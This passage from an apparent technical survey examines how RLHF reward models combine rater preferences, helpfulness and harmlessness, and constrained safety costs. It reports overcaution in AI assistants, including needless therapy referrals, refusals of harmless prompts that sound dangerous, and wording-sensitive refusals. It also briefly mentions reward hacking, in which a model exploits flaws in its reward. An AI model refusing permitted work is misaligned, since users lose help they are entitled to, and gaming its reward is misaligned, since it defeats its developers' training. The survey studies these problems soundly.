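The first average covers the assistant's own answers y to prompts x, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score.

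The second term is the KL penalty. It compares π, the model in training, with π_SFT, the same model after supervised fine-tuning. If training has made an answer 100 times as likely, the logarithm of that ratio is 4.6, and with OpenAI's β of 0.02, the penalty is 0.09. The penalty discourages the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model.

The last term is the pretraining objective, applied to ordinary text with a weight γ of 27.8. OpenAI added it because models trained without it scored worse than GPT-3, the underlying base model, on reading comprehension and on translation from French. A heavier KL penalty lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on two reading tests. The pretraining term reduced all these drops in score without making raters like the answers less, although InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on some of the tests.

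Even this single-reward method therefore trains the model to please the raters, stay close to a model that imitated good examples, and keep predicting text. OpenAI combined these three goals in a weighted sum, which Silver and colleagues say a scalar reward can represent, but the learned reward alone did not protect the model's other abilities.

The additional training took little compute compared with pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, together about 1.8 per cent of the pretraining figure. The 60 includes compute for the pretraining term.

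Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. When Ouyang and colleagues put examples of good behaviour in GPT-3's prompt, InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71 per cent. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the gap fell from 1.73 to 0.90, so a better prompt closed about half of it. Because a prompt changes nothing the model has learned, this suggests that a little reward did not create more ability than all the pretraining.

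More than 96 per cent of the fine-tuning data was in English, yet InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. GPT-3 could do these things too, with more careful prompting. Most of the ability seems to have come from pretraining, and the later stages made the model use it when asked. Reward added something beyond imitation, since raters preferred InstructGPT 73 per cent of the time over a model trained only on example answers. But the raters were judging how well the answers suited them, so their preference doesn't show that the model had learned to solve harder problems.

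### What one score hides

InstructGPT's raters agreed about 73 per cent of the time. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports agreement of 63 to 73 per cent across three well-known sets of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as noise around a shared judgement, but *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research showing that it can also come from ambiguous questions and different values. These causes are hard to separate in OpenAI's InstructGPT data because most comparisons were each rated by only one contractor.

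*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but the reward model does not receive, such as who the rater is. Its example is a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of the chatbot's users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students.

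If 80 per cent of users prefer an answer without the grant, the reward model scores that answer higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Suppose reading about the grant annoys a high-income student by 1 unit and benefits a low-income student by 50 units. Including the grant then benefits students by 9.2 units on average, but the reward model still gives the answer that includes it a lower score.

With more than two answers, the score can also differ from the majority's view. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the share of raters who prefer an answer to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

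Suppose answer A is blunt, B is gentle, and C is a clumsier version of B. Sixty per cent of raters rank them A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. The table shows the percentage of raters who prefer each answer to the others.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 40 | – | 100 | 70 |
| C | 40 | 0 | – | 20 |

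B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of Borda counting, which can fail to pick an answer that beats every other one head-to-head. The 60 per cent who prefer A could also make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B.

A would also win if C were left out of the comparison. Adding a near-copy that nobody prefers to the original has changed the result, and language models produce near-copies all the time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, which requires defining when two answers count as close.

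The same parameters determine all of a real reward model's scores, so the model can't set each score independently, as the Borda proof assumes it can. According to Halpern and colleagues, a linear reward model can therefore rank B above A even when every rater prefers A to B, because fitting the other comparisons reduces the total loss more. Their proof shows that such cases can be constructed, but not how common they are in practice.

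### Outnumbered raters

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derive what they call an impossibility result for training on a single reward. They compare how well an assistant serves one group of raters with how well a model trained only for that group would serve it. The shortfall is at least

constant × ε × (1 − η) / β²,

where η is the group's share of the raters, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. If two groups are equally distinctive, the guaranteed shortfall is four times as large for a group with 20 per cent of the raters as for one with 80 per cent. The result assumes unlimited data, a reward that is linear in a bounded set of features, and training that fully maximises the reward minus the KL penalty.

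"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result, because when groups want different answers to the same prompt, any assistant that treats everyone alike will serve some people worse than a tailored model would, however many rewards its developers used. Chakraborty and colleagues accept that learning a separate reward for each group does not by itself determine how one model should treat them all.

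Their experiments are better evidence against the single reward. In one, 80 per cent of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. GPT-2, a small language model, learned from the combined reward to write reviews that were positive but long. The minority did not get what it wanted, even though a short, positive review would have satisfied both groups.

In another experiment, GPT-4 simulated the raters. The table shows how often a single reward model's ranking of answers matched each group's as the first group came to outnumber the second.

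| Ratio of the two groups | Accuracy for the first group (per cent) | Accuracy for the second group (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 |
| 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 |
| 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 |
| 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 |

At 2:1, the second group would already have done slightly better with a coin toss.

As a remedy, Chakraborty and colleagues sorted raters into groups by their choices and trained a reward model for each group. At every step, they trained the assistant on the reward of whichever group was worst off. Against the original model, this assistant won 57.5 per cent of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60 per cent by the second's. An assistant trained on a single reward from the 10:1 data won 55 and 45 per cent. These figures are rough because the test had only 50 prompts and GPT-4 was the judge.

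### One number for a chosen compromise

The max-min method keeps the groups' rewards separate, but the assistant still learns from one number at each step. A defender of scalar reward can therefore accept these findings and attribute the problem to how developers arrive at that number.

Halpern and colleagues give an example in which one answer is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both answers average 2. Multiplying the two halves' values gives 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second, so the answer that everyone values equally scores higher. It also scores higher under the minimum, by 2 to 1. Each rule reflects a different idea of fairness, and each produces a single score.

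The ordinary Borda score can be defended on similar grounds. It favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, which may be a sensible, though bland, policy for a public assistant. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the score ranks answers by their average value to raters when disagreement follows the same pattern for every answer. The Pell Grant case does not meet that condition, because opinions are far more divided about the grant than about other advice. The researchers add that giving full weight to extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

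The KL penalty also affects how much a minority loses. If training had no pretraining term and reached the exact optimum, it would multiply the odds of A against B by exp(gap/β). For a 60–40 split, the factor is 1.5 when β is 1, so an assistant that began with equal probabilities would choose A 60 per cent of the time, as the raters did. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the factor is 1.5⁵⁰, or more than 600 million, and the assistant would almost never choose B. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the calculation shows that strong optimisation can turn a modest majority into near-certainty.

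A single score per answer fails when majority preferences run in a circle. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Bradley-Terry training gives all three answers the same score, so it wrongly predicts an even split for each pair. Nash learning from human feedback instead trains directly on the pairwise preferences, and here it would choose each answer a third of the time.

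### Recording disagreement

Information is often lost before anyone computes a score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited anonymous comparisons cannot, in general, reveal which answer has the highest average value. A vector reward trained on the same data would lack that information too. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains that many noisy choices from one person would show how much she cares, because people choose more consistently when the difference matters to them. But unlabelled users who each give a single comparison cannot be sorted into groups.

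Halpern and colleagues report that a population that doesn't care can't be distinguished from one evenly split between strong opposing views if each rater makes only one comparison. Two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the mix of views, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary. The time a rater takes to decide may also indicate how strongly they feel.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. The training data mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harm, and the test used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25 per cent of cases. Ranking answers by the low end of the predicted range reduced this to 13 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary requests fell from 68 to 66 per cent. Ranking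 them by the average of the range raised it to 32 per cent, worse than the ordinary model. The improvement therefore came from ranking by the low end, which was possible only because the model predicted a range.

Recent work extends this idea. *Diffusion Reward Models* proposes a model that can represent opinions about one answer that cluster around several different scores. *MixDPO* (2026) models differences in how strong preferences are, which earlier methods mostly treated as uniform. Comparisons alone do not determine the size of the spread, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all predicted choices unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding rough labels such as "good", "normal" and "bad", which it gets cheaply from other reward models or a language-model judge.

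*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single reward model with a small set of them. If 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, about 60 per cent of the reward models should score A higher. The number of models needed grows only in proportion to the accuracy required, regardless of the number of raters. Each reward model leads to its own policy, so a developer who wants a single assistant still has to choose among the policies or combine them.

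## Separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness

Developers want an assistant that helps its users but doesn't help them cause harm. The safest answer to a doubtful request is often a refusal, which is also the least useful answer. With a single score for both qualities, developers can't tell whether an answer scored low because it was harmful or because it was unhelpful. If the balance between the two is slightly wrong, training may produce an assistant that refuses far too often. Some developers have therefore trained a separate reward model for each quality.

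### Two kinds of judgement in one model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early assistant from Anthropic. Anthropic collected judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness separately. In one task, crowdworkers asked for help with any kind of written work and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful answer. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness. Anthropic then trained a single reward model on both sets, counting the less harmful answer as the better one.

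Bai and colleagues measured the tension between the two goals by varying the mix of training comparisons from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. A reward model trained on only one kind did much worse on the other than the 50% expected from random guessing, so it had learned to score the wrong answers higher. Much of this probably follows from how Anthropic collected the data. When somebody asks for help robbing a bank, the more helpful answer is usually the more harmful one.

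The conflict reduced accuracy less in larger models. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent in a model with 13 million parameters, but by 1.5 per cent in one with 52 billion. They suggest that the reward model may first identify the kind of request and then score the answer accordingly. Adding comparisons of summaries to the mixture did not hurt performance, so the difficulty seems to come from conflict between goals rather than simply from having several.

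The assistant itself was harder to balance. Many earlier versions told users who expressed the slightest displeasure to seek therapy or other professional help. Bai and colleagues explain that an assistant can score very well on harmlessness just by recognising and declining harmful requests, whereas being helpful takes more skill. The data also contained few examples of better responses to harmful requests, because the crowdworkers always picked the worse answer and continued the conversation from there. Anthropic partly corrected the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

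DeepMind divided the judgement further for Sparrow, a chatbot that can search the web (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). Preference models predicted which answer raters would choose, and a separate model predicted whether Sparrow had broken a given rule. The 23 rules included not offering financial advice. DeepMind trained Sparrow on both kinds of score. When people tried to make it break a particular rule, they succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations.

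### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta trained two complete reward models for its Llama 2 chat assistant, one for helpfulness and one for safety. According to Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, it collected about 1.4 million comparisons, with separate guidelines for each quality. Annotators also rated how much better the preferred answer was, from "negligibly" to "significantly". Training used these ratings to demand a wider gap in score for a clearer preference, by subtracting a margin m in the loss:

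−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

This recovers some of the information about strength that a bare choice between two answers loses.

In the safety data, annotators also recorded whether each answer was safe. Meta left out every pair in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer the safer answer. The data therefore favoured safety before Meta chose any rule for combining the scores.

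The table shows the percentage of answer pairs on which each reward model agreed with the human choice. "Clear preferences" are the pairs in which annotators rated one answer significantly better.

| Test comparisons | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's safety data | 64.5 | 62.8 |
| Meta's safety data, clear preferences | 94.3 | 89.9 |
| Meta's helpfulness data | 56.2 | 63.2 |
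| Meta's helpfulness data, clear preferences | 64.6 | 80.7 |
| Anthropic's harmlessness data | 74.7 | 71.0 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 55.4 | 72.0 |

Each model did best on its own subject, but the helpfulness model judged safety almost as well as the safety model did, while the safety model was only slightly better than chance at judging helpfulness. The training data probably explain this difference, since the helpfulness model also learned from a sample of the safety comparisons and only a tenth of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness. Some mixing may also be why neither model fell below chance, as Anthropic's unmixed models had. Touvron and colleagues conclude that separate models make the task easier, which is plausible, but these figures compare the two models only with each other, not with a single model trained equally on both kinds of data.

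### The switching rule

Meta then had to turn the two scores into one reward. For each answer, it used

- the safety score, if the prompt carried a flag as potentially unsafe or the safety score was below 0.15;
- the helpfulness score otherwise.

A threshold of this kind needs a safety score that is meaningful on its own, but comparisons determine only the gaps between scores. Meta also had answers labelled safe or unsafe, and it added a term to the loss that trained the safety model to distinguish them. When it did so, the share of unsafe answers the model identified at a cutoff of 0.5 rose from 73.0 to 90.4 per cent. At the lower cutoff of 0.15, 89 per cent of the answers that scored below it in Meta's safety test were unsafe, but only 55 per cent of the unsafe answers scored that low. On a prompt without a flag, the other 45 per cent would have received their helpfulness score as the reward.

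Suppose one user asks for a recipe for Christmas Crack, a sweet, and another asks for a scam email requesting $10,000. Both requests appear in *Llama 2*, but the scores here are only illustrative. Only the scam prompt is flagged. The safety model gives the recipe a somewhat low score because of the word "crack".

| Request | Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
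| Recipe | Full recipe | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Recipe | General tips on making sweets | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Recipe | Refusal | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Scam email | The email | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Scam email | Refusal with advice on spotting scams | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Scam email | Bare refusal | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The rule gives the highest rewards to the full recipe and to the bare refusal of the scam, which no fixed weighted sum of the scores can do. Compared with the general tips, the full recipe gains 0.30 in helpfulness and loses 0.40 in safety, so it wins only if helpfulness counts more than 1.33 times as much as safety. But once helpfulness counts more than 1.25 times as much, the scam email wins too. The switching rule avoids this by using a different score for each request.

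The example also exposes a weakness of the rule. Helpfulness counts for nothing on a flagged prompt, so the bare refusal beats the refusal that comes with useful advice. Nor does the rule always put safety first. On a prompt without a flag, an answer with a safety score of 0.14 earns a reward of 0.14, which is more than the perfectly safe refusal of the recipe earns. (Meta rescaled the rewards before training and subtracted a KL penalty. The rescaling doesn't change their order.)

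Touvron and colleagues also tested how much safety training reduces helpfulness. They kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples and gradually added up to 100,000 safety examples. The average safety score rose considerably, while the average helpfulness score stayed the same. However, both scores came from Meta's own reward models, and the assistant refused more harmless requests. It wrongly refused only about 0.05 per cent of ordinary prompts, but a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen because they sound dangerous, including the request for Christmas Crack. The two goals still conflicted, but on a kind of request too rare to affect the average much.

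### DeepSeek-R1's final stage

DeepSeek added helpfulness and safety rewards to R1's training only in the last round of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a separate reward model for each. To train the helpfulness model, DeepSeek had one of its earlier models compare pairs of answers four times each, with the answers in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scores only R1's final answer, while the safety model also scores its reasoning, because harmful content can appear there too.

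The total reward looks like a plain sum:

reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward.

The reasoning reward comes from programs that check R1's answers. The general reward is a reward model's score plus a reward for the correct format. The language reward is the share of words in R1's reasoning that are in the intended language. DeepSeek kept the language reward, even though it slightly lowered performance, because people find the resulting reasoning easier to read.

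In practice, DeepSeek's sum also mostly switches between rewards depending on the type of prompt. Checking programs score reasoning problems, and reward models score general requests. DeepSeek assigned each general request to either the helpfulness data or the safety data and used only the matching reward model. An answer to a safety prompt therefore gets no credit for being useful, as under Meta's rule for flagged prompts. DeepSeek's formula has no safety threshold for the other prompts.

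GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt and rescales their rewards, so it never weighs a helpfulness score directly against a safety score. The balance between helpfulness and safety depends largely on how many prompts of each kind DeepSeek includes. Anthropic had adjusted its assistant in much the same way, by changing the share of helpfulness prompts.

DeepSeek used the general prompts and their reward models only in the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, to limit reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. The same problem had led DeepSeek to avoid learned rewards for R1-Zero. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says that learned rewards become feasible only once earlier training has made the model's reasoning solid. According to Lambert, Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed R1's overall recipe.

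### Multiplying the scores for GPT-5

When OpenAI trained GPT-5, it scored every answer to a safety-related prompt for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that OpenAI's earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This made them sensitive to wording. For example, o3 answered a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks, but refused to give the same information when the request was worded slightly more suspiciously.

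For GPT-5, a safety score s and a helpfulness score h each run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s.

A serious violation has a safety score of 0 and earns no reward, however helpful it is. Low-severity violations get values in between. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering a safe alternative. With the illustrative scores above, the refusal with advice on scams now earns 0.24, the bare refusal about 0.10 and the scam email less than 0.05. But the general tips earn 0.40 and the full recipe only 0.32, because the safety model rates the recipe as less safe than it is, and multiplication always counts the safety score. Multiplication makes better use of both scores than a switch does, but it depends more on their accuracy.

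Multiplying the scores can also put a compromise first when no weighted sum would. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, a second scores the reverse, and a third scores 0.45 on both. Under any weighted sum, one of the two extreme answers ranks first. The products are 0.09, 0.09 and about 0.20, so the third answer ranks first. This meets part of Vamplew and colleagues' mathematical objection to weighted sums while still producing a single number.

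Yuan and colleagues tested the approach on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The new method made answers safer on requests that could serve either good or bad purposes, while safety stayed about the same on clearly harmless or malicious ones. It also made the safe answers more helpful and the remaining violations less severe. OpenAI made these measurements itself. The new method also changed the example answers used in fine-tuning as well as the reward, so the improvement can't be attributed to multiplication alone.

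How cautious an assistant will be depends on the formula, what the safety model classifies as a violation, how often it is wrong, and how many of the training prompts concern safety. Outsiders would need to know all of this to compare two assistants.

### Separate scores, one reward

Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI partly did what Vamplew and colleagues recommend by keeping safety as a separate objective. This let them define helpfulness and safety separately, test each reward model on the quality it scored, and see which score an answer failed on. None of them simply added a helpfulness score to a safety score for the same answer, which is consistent with Vamplew and colleagues' warning about weighted sums.

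However, the rebuttal also recommends that the agent itself learn from the separate rewards, so that it can adapt immediately when priorities change. Llama 2's assistant never received its two scores separately. If Meta had raised the safety threshold from 0.15 to 0.30, the assistant would have behaved the same until Meta retrained it.

As with the max-min method, a defender of scalar reward can say that these developers only found better ways to calculate one number. A scalar reward doesn't have to be a fixed weighted sum, and it can depend on the prompt in any way the designer likes. Anthropic's experiments give this view some support, because a single large reward model handled both kinds of judgement fairly well, perhaps by learning on its own which kind to apply to each prompt.

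Separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness are more accurately described as a way to give the assistant a better scalar reward than as a way to train it on two rewards. Keeping the scores separate is more clearly useful to designers, who have to notice when an assistant is becoming useless or dangerous. To show that the assistant also benefits from seeing both scores, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical assistants, one on the separate scores and one on their combination, and compare them after changing the relative priority of helpfulness and harmlessness. Some researchers have set a limit on harm and let training adjust how heavily harm counts, rather than fixing its weight in advance.

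## Safety as a constraint on cost

Developers may find it easier to decide how much harm is acceptable than to choose how heavily to weigh it against helpfulness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, describes a method based on this idea. It makes an assistant as helpful as possible while keeping average estimated harm below a set limit.

### The reward model and the cost model

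Anthropic had collected judgements of helpfulness and harm on different conversations, but for Safe RLHF, crowdworkers judged both on the same answers. They first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as financial crime and self-harm, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the paper's example, somebody asks how to become a serial killer, and the answer that complies is more helpful but less safe than the refusal.

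Separating the questions made the workers somewhat more consistent. They agreed with one another 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they had to give one overall preference.

The reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The cost model learns from the harm comparisons to give the more harmful answer a higher score. Like Meta's safety model for Llama 2, it also learns from the safety labels. Its loss is

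−log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂).

C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two answers, and s is +1 for an answer that workers marked harmful and −1 for one they marked safe. The last two terms push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so the sign of the cost classifies an answer as harmful or safe. A cost of 2 corresponds to an 88 per cent probability that the answer is harmful, and a cost of −2 to 12 per cent. Over the three rounds of training, the sign matched the workers' labels for 85 to 96 per cent of test answers.

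### The limit and the multiplier

Ideally, no answer would have a cost above zero. Dai and colleagues start from that requirement, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee it for every answer a model might write. Strictly speaking, a language model could never meet it, because it gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. They therefore limit the average:

maximise the average reward, subject to average cost ≤ limit.

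To train on this objective, they use a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which converts the limit into an adjustable penalty. The problem becomes a game in which the assistant tries to make the following quantity small and the multiplier, which cannot be negative, tries to make it large:

−average reward + λ × (average cost − limit).

If the average cost is above the limit, raising λ increases the quantity without bound. If the cost is below the limit, the best λ is zero, and only the reward counts.

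Training alternates between two updates:

1. The assistant writes answers, and the two models score them. The PPO algorithm then adjusts the assistant to increase (R − λC) / (1 + λ), where R is the reward. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the combined weight constant. When λ is 1, reward and cost each have a weight of one half. When λ is 3, the weights are one quarter and three quarters.
2. The algorithm compares a moving average of recent costs with the limit and updates the multiplier by the rule ln λ(new) = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − limit), where α sets the speed.

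Suppose λ is 1 and α is 0.04, the value in the later rounds. Then λ rises to 1.08 if the average cost is 2 above the limit and falls to 0.92 if it is 2 below. Safe RLHF also includes a KL penalty and a text-prediction term, as InstructGPT's training did.

### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started with a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. It suited the experiment because it gave both harmful and harmless answers, often to the same prompt. They trained it in three rounds, each with new answers, new labels and newly trained reward and cost models. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

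Crowdworkers judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent after the third round. Human judges also compared the models' answers, and Dai and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings. The rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, the final model would win about 89 per cent of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80 per cent on harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

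The fall in harmful answers is large partly because the starting model was so unsafe. Dai and colleagues also chose the test prompts themselves, including some from their own attacks. Their comparisons with other training methods are more informative about Safe RLHF. In one, workers gave a single overall preference between the first-round answers. Training on those preferences improved helpfulness notably, but it improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

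They also replaced the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more favoured harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still judged the resulting models worse than Safe RLHF.

### A mixture that no fixed weight selects

In some cases, a limit on average cost has a best solution that no fixed weight will pick out. Suppose an assistant can give two answers to a prompt. Answer X has a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, answer Y has a reward of 2 and a cost of −2, and the average cost may not exceed 0. If the assistant gives X with probability p, the averages are

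cost = 4p − 2(1 − p) = 6p − 2,

reward = 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p.

The cost stays within the limit as long as p is at most 1/3. Since the reward rises with p, the best policy gives X one third of the time and Y two thirds, for an average reward of about 4.67. Always giving Y would also stay within the limit, but would earn only 2.

Suppose the developer uses a fixed weight λ and trains on reward minus λ times cost. X then scores 10 − 4λ and Y scores 2 + 2λ. If λ is below 4/3, X scores higher, so the best policy always gives X and breaks the limit. If λ is above 4/3, the best policy always gives Y and loses more than half of the attainable reward. If λ is exactly 4/3, both answers score 4.67, so every mixture of them does equally well, and so does always giving X. No fixed weight therefore makes the one-third mixture the only best policy.

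Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls the belief that the right weight solves such problems the "scalarization fallacy". When only a single reward counts, at least one of the best policies never randomises, but with a limit on an average, every such policy may be worse than a mixture. He concludes that the reward hypothesis appears limiting for such problems. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, likewise show that no fixed reward can express a broader class of problems, which includes those with constraints. Singh co-wrote both this paper and "Reward is enough". The paper recasts these problems as a game in which the reward changes as the policy does, much as Safe RLHF's combined reward changes with λ.

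Even if the weight can change, the policy may not settle on the right mixture of actions. In Szepesvári's simulation of a similar two-action problem, the policy settled on the right mixture when the multiplier adjusted faster than the policy, but kept swinging from one action to the other when the multiplier adjusted more slowly. He remarks that nearly all the papers that updated the two at different speeds had made the multiplier the slower one.

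*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) defends the hypothesis by questioning whether a constrained objective is a proper goal. It requires goals to satisfy the axiom of independence, under which a preference between two options should not change when both are mixed with the same third option. The example above violates this axiom. Always giving X breaks the limit, so always giving Y is better. But if the assistant must give Y two thirds of the time, giving X in the remaining third is better than giving Y. The defence depends on accepting the axiom, which a developer who wants to limit average harm may reasonably reject.

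The difficulty is also usually smaller than the example suggests. Szepesvári notes that a problem with n constraints always has a best policy that randomises in at most n situations. An assistant that answers thousands of prompts under one limit on average cost therefore needs to randomise on at most one of them. For the others, a fixed weight can determine the answer, and the average cost can come close to the limit without any randomising.

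### The effect of the KL penalty

The example has no KL penalty, but language-model training usually does. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), for example, includes one in the constrained objective. With the penalty, each fixed weight has exactly one best policy, which gives every answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × exp((r − λc) / β),

where r and c are the answer's reward and cost, π_ref is the reference model and β is the weight of the penalty.

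If the reference model gives X and Y equal probabilities and β is 1, the odds of X against Y are exp(8 − 6λ). The table compares the best policies with and without the penalty.

| Weight on cost (λ) | Share of X without a KL penalty | Share of X with the penalty | Average cost with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 per cent | 88 per cent | 3.3 |
| 4/3 | Any share | 50 per cent | 1.0 |
| 1.45 | 0 | 33 per cent | 0.0 |
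| 2 | 0 | 2 per cent | −1.9 |

A fixed weight of about 1.45 now recovers the constrained solution. At that weight, X scores 4.2 and Y scores 4.9, so maximizing the combined reward alone would still lead the assistant to always give Y. With the KL penalty, the assistant still sometimes gives X, because moving further from the reference model's even split would increase the penalty more than the reward. The penalty depends on how often the assistant gives each answer, so it isn't just another fixed reward for each answer.

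Finding the right weight requires solving the problem first. In the example, the right weight is (8 + ln 2)/6, or about 1.45. The ln 2 comes from the odds of 1 to 2 that just satisfy the limit, so the developer must know the best mixture before calculating the weight. If the developer lowers the limit to −1, the best share of X falls to one sixth and the right weight rises to 1.60. Changing the reference model or β would also change the right weight.

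With a light penalty, a small error in the weight has a large effect. When β is 0.1, increasing the weight from 1.34 to 1.35 reduces the share of X from 40 to 27 per cent. Averaging over many different prompts would usually make the change more gradual.

In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) use this result to avoid Safe RLHF's alternating updates, which they say take a lot of computation and are often unstable. They first collect answers from the reference model (in one illustration, 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts), score them and calculate the weight that would meet the limit. They then train the assistant once, with that weight fixed. The calculation is manageable because it involves only one unknown for each limit, however large the language model is.

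Their result also raises a question about Dai and colleagues' comparison of Safe RLHF with fixed weights. In theory, the best policy for any fixed weight earns the highest possible reward, after the KL penalty, for its average cost. A weight of 1 or 2 might miss the desired limit, but it should not give a worse trade-off than Safe RLHF. The advantage Dai and colleagues found may therefore come from training that stopped short of the best policy, or from differences between GPT-4's judgements and the training scores. They also didn't test any weight between 1 and 2, where the right weight lies in the example above.

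### Limits that hold only on average

In the example, the cost model classifies one third of the best policy's answers as harmful. The policy still meets the limit because its safer answers bring down their average cost. Very safe answers to ordinary questions can likewise offset harmful answers to dangerous ones. A limit below zero, such as the −3 in Safe RLHF's later rounds, leaves less room for this but still does not rule out any particular harmful answer.

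Most later work still limits the average cost. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) also limits expected cost, and criticises Safe RLHF mainly for the memory and computation needed to train a reward model, a cost model and an assistant. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same alternating updates to models that also handle images. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still treated Dai and colleagues' objective as standard, and used their released reward and cost models in an experiment on a model with only 70 million parameters.

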